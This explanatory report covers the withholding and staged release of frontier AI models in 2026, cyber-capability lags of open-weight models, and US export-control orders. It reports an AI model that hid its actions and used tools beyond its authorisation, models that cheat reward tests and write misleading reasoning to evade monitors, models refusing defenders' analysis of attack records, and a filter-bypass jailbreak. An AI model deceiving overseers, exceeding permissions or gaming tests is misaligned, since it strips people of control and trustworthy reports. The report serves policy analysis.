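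Whether a head start helps depends on how long repairs take. People who find a weakness in software conventionally keep it secret for up to 90 days so that the software's maker can fix it and users can install the fix. Mythos Preview's partners had a head start of 63 days before the public got a comparable model. If Fable 5 had been released without filters, attackers could have used it to find many unpatched weaknesses. The filters therefore protect the public more than the head start did.

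A list of partners also covers few of the organisations at risk. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it had admitted about 200. Organisations outside Glasswing still benefit, because a fix to Linux protects every hospital that installs it. But such a fix doesn't protect software that a hospital wrote for itself, or a hospital that doesn't install updates.

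Weaker models can partly make up for a lack of access to the strongest ones. Within three weeks of the launch of Anthropic's code-scanning tool, companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale to the public, to patch more than 2,100 weaknesses. That is many times the 75 serious open-source patches, despite the weaker model, though the severity of the bugs probably varied more. The companies were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. For many defenders, money for engineers may be worth more than early access to the strongest model.

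Developers also have commercial reasons for these programmes. Flynn describes Fairwind as open to government agencies, security firms and a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, so a company that wants early access has a reason to buy Google's other services.

### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra

Google withheld its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, for less than two weeks. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 but did not release it to the public then (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A small group of testers working on cyber defence got access first. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan would be next, once Google was satisfied that the model was robust, and that the company gave no date beyond "soon".

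On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone, but in practice users had to pay. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report, lists those with access as developers, businesses and subscribers to two paid plans. Vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program got a version without the filters on hacking.

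The thirteen-day delay was slightly shorter than the average time it took to patch a serious bug that Mythos Preview found, so by itself it can't have helped defenders much, although Google's partners had been working with its earlier security models since the summer. The delay looks more like the last stage of testing before a launch. The lasting restriction is on the unfiltered version.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the month it announced the rating. It was therefore willing to release a model with a dangerous ability, provided it trusted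 the model's safeguards.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model hid what it had or hadn't done during a task and used outside tools and services beyond what the task called for without asking permission, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra at both staying within its authority and reporting its actions.

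Restricting access to trusted partners would not have solved this problem. Vetting keeps a model away from people with bad intentions, but a deceptive model can still deceive the users who pass.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch and never released it. Seven weeks after the cancellation, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. The cancellation therefore delayed customers' next upgrade by between two and a half and seven weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a test of professional work, on which the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

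### Models that may never come out

In late 2026, the strongest models are ones that developers keep for their own use. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Neither model had been released to the public by 24 November, when the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* described them (Mills, 2026). Other mathematicians can read the proofs and build on them, but they can't use the models on their own problems.

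More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies spoke to Mills. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, which the companies had struggled to make safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believe safe release is possible. Some want future frontier models to stay inside the companies for good, and others want to stop training new ones.

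They gave two technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers also watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If both trends continue, the usual tests will give less and less assurance about each new model.

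Mills's sources are anonymous, and she gives no figure for how many of their colleagues agree. Predictions that a model can never be released also have a poor short-term record, since Anthropic quickly went from having no adequate filters to selling Fable 5. But those filters deal with harmful requests from users. The employees mainly fear models that deceive the people in charge of them, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, and nobody has a comparable remedy for that.

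Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins during training and covers its own use of its models. The attack on Hugging Face supports the spokesperson's view, because it began while OpenAI was internally testing models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's research systems.

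OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and isolated risky work from the internet. Automated monitors now check its stronger models as they train and use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

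Some people suggested to Mills that companies keep their strongest models internal and sell outsiders products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. This would reduce misuse, since a customer who buys a drug design cannot ask the model for a virus. It would also leave a few companies to decide which problems the best AI works on.

### Why developers hold back and why they release

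An unreleased model costs as much to train as a released one but brings in no subscriptions. A developer that waits also risks losing customers to rivals, because switching is easy. Google released Argon after months of delays and, in Reuters' words, was "seeking to regain ground" against OpenAI and Anthropic. Argon's introductory price was to double after 30 November.

Competition can also weaken the rules for release, because one developer's weak safeguards can lead others to relax theirs. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment.

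Investors mostly favour release because they want growth, and since November Anthropic has had public shareholders to satisfy. Employees at both companies told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. But a disaster would hurt investors too. A developer that shares a model with 200 vetted partners rather than a billion users faces far fewer potential lawsuits over harm and can more easily find out who misused the model.

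How holding back a model affects a developer's reputation depends on the audience. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell attracts governments and large companies, and advertises its abilities for free. Individual customers may react badly, as they did to Fable 5's hidden limits on machine-learning research.

Scarce computing capacity is also a reason to hold a model back, because chips used to serve customers can't be used to train the next model at the same time. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. Mythos Preview's short partner list and high price would also have reduced the number of chips needed to serve it. Anthropic cited security as its reason for not releasing Mythos Preview, and outsiders can't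 check how much capacity mattered.

Withholding a model also protects a developer's lead. Competitors can train their own models on the answers of a model they can buy access to, which is why Fable 5's filters look for such attempts. They can't do this with a withheld model, but the developer's staff can still use it to build the next one. These advantages are largest, and the lost sales easiest to bear, when no rival has a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

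### Two earlier cases of restraint

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019, when it was a small research organisation with few customers. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied the risks, then released the full model in November. By then two computer-science graduates had built and published a close copy.

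OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but that doesn't show whether the nine-month delay was worthwhile. Releasing smaller versions first may have given researchers time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm whenever it was released. Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that academics couldn't examine the model. People made the same complaints about later withheld models, which were far more capable.

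Biologists went further in July 1974, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded.

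As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium, although no law required them to. This was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and almost nobody was making money from the technique yet. The request covered a short list of experiments, and the organisers had already planned the meeting that would decide what came next. AI developers have customers, shareholders and close rivals, and they have planned no such meeting. The biologists also gave up the experiments, whereas a developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it.

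## How long withholding works before substitutes arrive

A developer that withholds a model delays people only until they get a substitute, meaning another model or method that gives them roughly the same ability. The wait varies by user. An intelligence agency with its own researchers may get a substitute soon, whereas a small water company may have to wait until somebody sells one cheaply.

Whether one model can substitute for another depends on the task. A model that finds software flaws as well as Claude Mythos Preview can replace it for that purpose, even if it is much worse at breaking into a network.

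### Routes to a substitute

Another developer may build a similar model independently, as two graduates did with GPT-2. A commercial rival that does so has a strong incentive to sell the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reserved it for the partners in Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that both models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The two may not have been equally capable, and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards.

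An open-weight model is a more lasting substitute, because users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the developer can't make users install a corrected version.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, usually produces a weaker copy. Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy but still needs the computers to run it. People whom a developer has barred can buy access through someone who has an account.

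A developer can block some of these routes more easily than others. If it keeps a model entirely inside the company, outsiders can't distil it or buy access to it, but a rival can still build an equivalent.

The more routes someone has to a substitute for a withheld model, the shorter their expected wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month and that the routes are independent, so their rates add. If one route takes two years on average, someone with three such routes waits eight months on average, and blocking one of the three lengthens the wait to a year. Better protection against theft therefore adds little delay if a rival is about to sell a similar model.

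### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to time, because their release dates are public and anybody can test them. In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models from American companies. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest called for ten years' experience. AISI then matched each open-weight model with the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

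GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February, four months earlier. V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was also seven months older.

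AISI concluded that the best open-weight model trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month lag is on short tasks and is clearly below the old range, but the 7-month lag is on longer simulated attacks and falls within it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

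Substitutes can be much cheaper than the models they replace. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower ability.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals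 in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The top models gained the ability to run any code they chose, the most serious outcome, in about 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best models did so in six and seven. Even K3's result is worrying, because an attacker can try again. If its true success rate is 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and the attacker started inside it.

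AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in useful hacking ability between K3 and a public American model with its filters on was therefore smaller than the scores suggest. But K3 is hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips, as Commey notes, so a small hospital can download the model but can't run it on its own machines.

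Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known weaknesses, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It still trailed both at exploiting weaknesses. Using a broader measure that combined several tests, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), written for Epoch AI, found GLM-5.3 much further behind, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

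Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills. Its score on tests of exploiting security weaknesses more than doubled within about two months, and Z.ai had not expected hacking ability to improve so quickly. A limit on the largest training runs might not prevent such a jump.

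Publishers of open-weight models can also hold back. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights and gave selected security partners access first. An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. In October Moonshot went further and deliberately made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less able to write working attacks (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

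K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted organisations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro's weights from 4 November, so the lag was about five months.

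### How far they trail in general ability

Estimates for general ability vary more. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, using Epoch AI's index, which merges many tests into one score. The gap in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had estimated three months in October 2025 (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*), but in September 2026 its test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly gave a lag of about seven months.

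The evidence doesn't show whether open-weight models lag more in hacking or in general ability. Epoch's figures suggest a longer lag in hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. These differences probably come as much from the choice of tests as from the models.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones.

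The measured delay also depends on which dates are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a public closed model had scored as high. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. However, this method tends to give the shortest wait. When its weights came out, K3.1 Pro matched the 64-day-old Fable 5.1 and also outscored Fable 5, which Anthropic had released nearly five months earlier.

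Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use. If a developer finishes a model and keeps it private for three months before selling it, the lag doesn't include those months. The developer can therefore be the only one with the ability for much longer than the published figures.

People with demanding work may not accept a substitute that seems nearly as good. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) says that open-weight models are less useful for theoretical physics than the best closed ones and usually lag them by six months to a year. Physicists whose universities allowed them only open-weight models would be at a disadvantage. Withholding can therefore delay a physicist longer than it delays a fraudster who only needs passable emails.

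### Commey's model of who waits longest

If withholding delays attackers by six months and defenders by two years, it may do more harm than good. Commey's mathematical model compares such delays across three groups: well-resourced adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; casual attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and ordinary defenders, such as small organisations and volunteers who maintain software.

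In Commey's main example, adversaries need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need 1.43. One year after the developer withholds the model, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Withholding gives the advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster.

By the same figures, a public release after a year would give the ability to the 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders who still lacked it, so it would help defenders more if both groups found the model equally useful. But it would help casual attackers most, because few of them would have found a substitute on their own. The fact that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders is therefore not enough to justify release.

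Restrictions can hinder defenders, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. Commey recounts that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The substitute helped, but nobody measured how much longer the work would have taken without it.

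Commey also works out how likely a head start is to succeed. A developer gives a model to chosen defenders now and to the public T years later. The head start succeeds if the defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate m a year and adversaries find substitutes at rate s, the chance of success is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

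The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries when there is no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the public release.

In Commey's example, m is 2.5, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. Adversaries need 12.6 months on average because s is 0.95. The last column of the table below instead uses an s of 2.18, which means an average wait of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range for open-weight models.

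| Public release after | Chance of success if adversaries need 12.6 months on average | If they need 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks | 33% | 30% |
| Six months | 60% | 48% |
| One year | 70% | 53% |
| Never | 72% | 53% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the lag between two models' release dates can differ from the time an adversary needs to get a substitute. An adversary might steal a model sooner, or might lack the chips to run an open-weight model for months after its release.

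With a nine-week head start, about what Mythos Preview's partners had, the adversaries' speed hardly matters. Even if they never found a substitute, the chance of success would be only 35%, because most defenders wouldn't finish in time. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the figure in the last column from 30% to 49%. With a one-year head start, the adversaries' speed matters much more, and waiting longer than a year adds almost nothing.

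Defenders may well be slower than Commey assumes. A fix protects people only once they install it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders also slow down when many flaws are disclosed at once. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that strained emergency security teams. In Commey's most pessimistic example, where defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

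The model then compares four policies: controlling access indefinitely, giving defenders a head start before a public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost no safeguards. Each is best under some assumptions. Indefinite control is best when casual misuse would be severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Publishing weights with safeguards does better when many independent defenders would use the weights well, even though skilled attackers can remove the safeguards. If a hostile state already has an equivalent AI model, withholding does not weaken that state, and the remaining reasons to withhold are the threat from casual attackers and the risk of irreversible losses.

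Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, indefinite control in 18% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7%. Indefinite control's share rose to 32% with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 8% with a narrower one. Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Nobody has yet measured how long adversaries or ordinary defenders take to get a usable substitute.

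The model also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. An open-weight release breaks that assumption, because attackers and defenders can download the weights on the same day. The outcome then depends on which group puts them to use faster.

### What happens if the leader stops

Commey takes the rate at which substitutes arrive as given. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models part of what determines that rate. A follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader's advances, which spread through publications, products and people who change jobs. The further behind the follower is, the more it can learn from the leader. If the leader stops improving its models, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own research.

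A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, catching up takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the original lead. Here u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the follower takes about 12 months to close a six-month lead.

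In Gan's full model, which also allows the follower's research to speed up, the follower starts six months behind and catches up in 12 months. It initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Halving the rate at which the leader's advances reach the follower lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. The time does not double, because the follower's own research continues. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity instead, as chip controls might do, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months.

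These figures assume the leader has completely stopped improving its models while the follower works at full speed. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the 81% share to fit them. The results also don't account for the cost of slowing the spread of the leader's advances, or whether anyone could do it.

A developer that withholds a finished model usually keeps working on the next one. Its new advances still reach followers, so a follower that stays six months behind will match the withheld model in about six months. Secrecy could lengthen that time by giving the follower less to learn from.

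Gan mainly analyzes an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Even if both comply, they keep adding computing power, so the country that is behind could catch up faster if it secretly resumed work. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Each country then needs to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. After almost 19 months in Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement can't work at all. These results depend on values that Gan assigned to survival, power and monitoring for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last.

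## Governments that decide when a model may be released

A government can make the release decision instead of the developer. It can offer to test a model before release, order a company to withhold or withdraw one, require every developer to file documents or pass a review, or ask a company to wait. In 2026 the US government did all of these except require every developer to pass a review, which China has done since 2023.

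| Instrument | Legal basis | Who decides | Speed | What a developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review (US executive order, June 2026) | The developer's consent | Officials decide which models qualify, and the developer decides whether to take part | Up to 30 days, then a further period for trusted partners | Decline to take part |
| Binding order (US Commerce Department letter, June 2026) | Export control law | The commerce secretary | Hours | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue |
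| Standing approval or filing (China) | Regulations that apply to every provider | The internet regulator | Usually months | Correct the faults and apply again |
| Informal request (US, cryptography research, 2026) | None | Whichever officials ask, and the developer | As fast as the developer agrees | Refuse and risk a binding order |

### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration started with voluntary tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump then shelved a draft executive order that would have required developers to give the government access 90 days before release. Less than two weeks later, senior aides persuaded him to sign a version that shortened the access period to 30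 days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns "covered frontier models". The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose the trusted partners that will get it early.

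In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports described them as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so the total delay could be much longer than a month.

Open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, so a delay of a month or two would not by itself let them catch up. It also gives defenders little time. Suppose trusted partners get a model 30 days before the public, defenders need 4.8 months on average to protect themselves, and adversaries need 5.5 months to find a substitute. Commey's formula then gives defenders a 17% chance of finishing before both the adversaries and the public release.

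The order doesn't give the government power to block a release. Its review provisions can't be read as authorising compulsory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Developers can ignore the review, but those that take part can't use the order to sue officials over delays. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told CGTN (2026) that the government needed the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

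Part of the order is meant to speed up the use of AI. It instructs the federal cybersecurity agency to help security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kinds of defenders that would otherwise wait longest for them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department issued a compulsory one. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 to the public for three days. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States.

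The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans (The Next Web, 2026). Its older models stayed on sale.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which informs one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to particular customers in China. The letters are fast and often a first step towards a public rule, but the department does not publish them, so outsiders can't examine the evidence. Earlier letters targeted particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national.

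The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak. According to press reports that the law firm Mayer Brown summarises in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's filters and reach its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

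Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but some independent experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. Mayer Brown, however, thinks the models' reported abilities give some factual support to the government's fear that foreign military intelligence services would use them. Both views could be right, because a model can be dangerous without its filters even if this jailbreak exposed little of that danger.

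Anthropic also objected that no developer can make its filters perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted Congress to create that power by law, with clear rules and published technical grounds.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then give the model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, which had more filters and which Anthropic had designed to be safe for the public. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who used the models, since it had approved the users of Mythos 5 and could not approve every user of Fable 5.

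OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. At the administration's request, it gave access to only about 20 government-approved customers, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at attacking, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company accepted the limit as a temporary step towards wider release within weeks, but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

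No published order required OpenAI to comply, but refusing would have been risky because the government had just forced the company's main competitor to withdraw two models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models, with no law or oversight.

The Commerce Department ended the order against Anthropic on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The order had lasted 18 days, probably too short a time to change how widely people use AI, especially since customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. The lasting effect may be on foreign companies, which now know that the US government can cut off an American model without notice. Some may prefer an open-weight model they can run themselves.

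### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order rested on an unusual reading of export law. Users of Fable 5 send requests over the internet and get answers, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. For the letter to be lawful, the Commerce Department had to show that the model is something it can regulate, that answering a foreigner's request exports the model, and that the provisions Lutnick cited allow a ban on all foreigners.

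Export rules cover "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model as technology. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled models' weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they help someone make a controlled item, but Lutnick's letter named the models and not their answers.

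The hardest point for the government is showing that access to a model is an export. Under the rules, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model does not release it, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code, and those advisory opinions remain on its website.

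The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers to foreign developers could let them gradually copy the model, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for AI. The government has a stronger case over Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

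Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule might justify refusing access to particular users, but it is a weak basis for excluding a Canadian lawyer. The other provision he cited, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is broader but still applies only to exports.

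Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to items it already controls. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. If the bill passed, the department would still have to show that a model is one of those items.

A federal court in Washington, D.C. nearly had to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government there on 23 June. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product, and argued that the order exceeded the department's powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers have to make broad arguments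 like this one.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government can send a similar letter at any time. A suspension of a few weeks will probably end before any court can give a final judgment on it.

### The unpublished framework and the White House accord

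The administration finished the details of its voluntary review in early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the public did not see it. The document was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

Officials described Trump's AI framework to people in the industry. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the review covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open-weight models, although nobody can recall them after release. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer for American tests anyway, but American ones such as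 Amazon's Ergo are also exempt.

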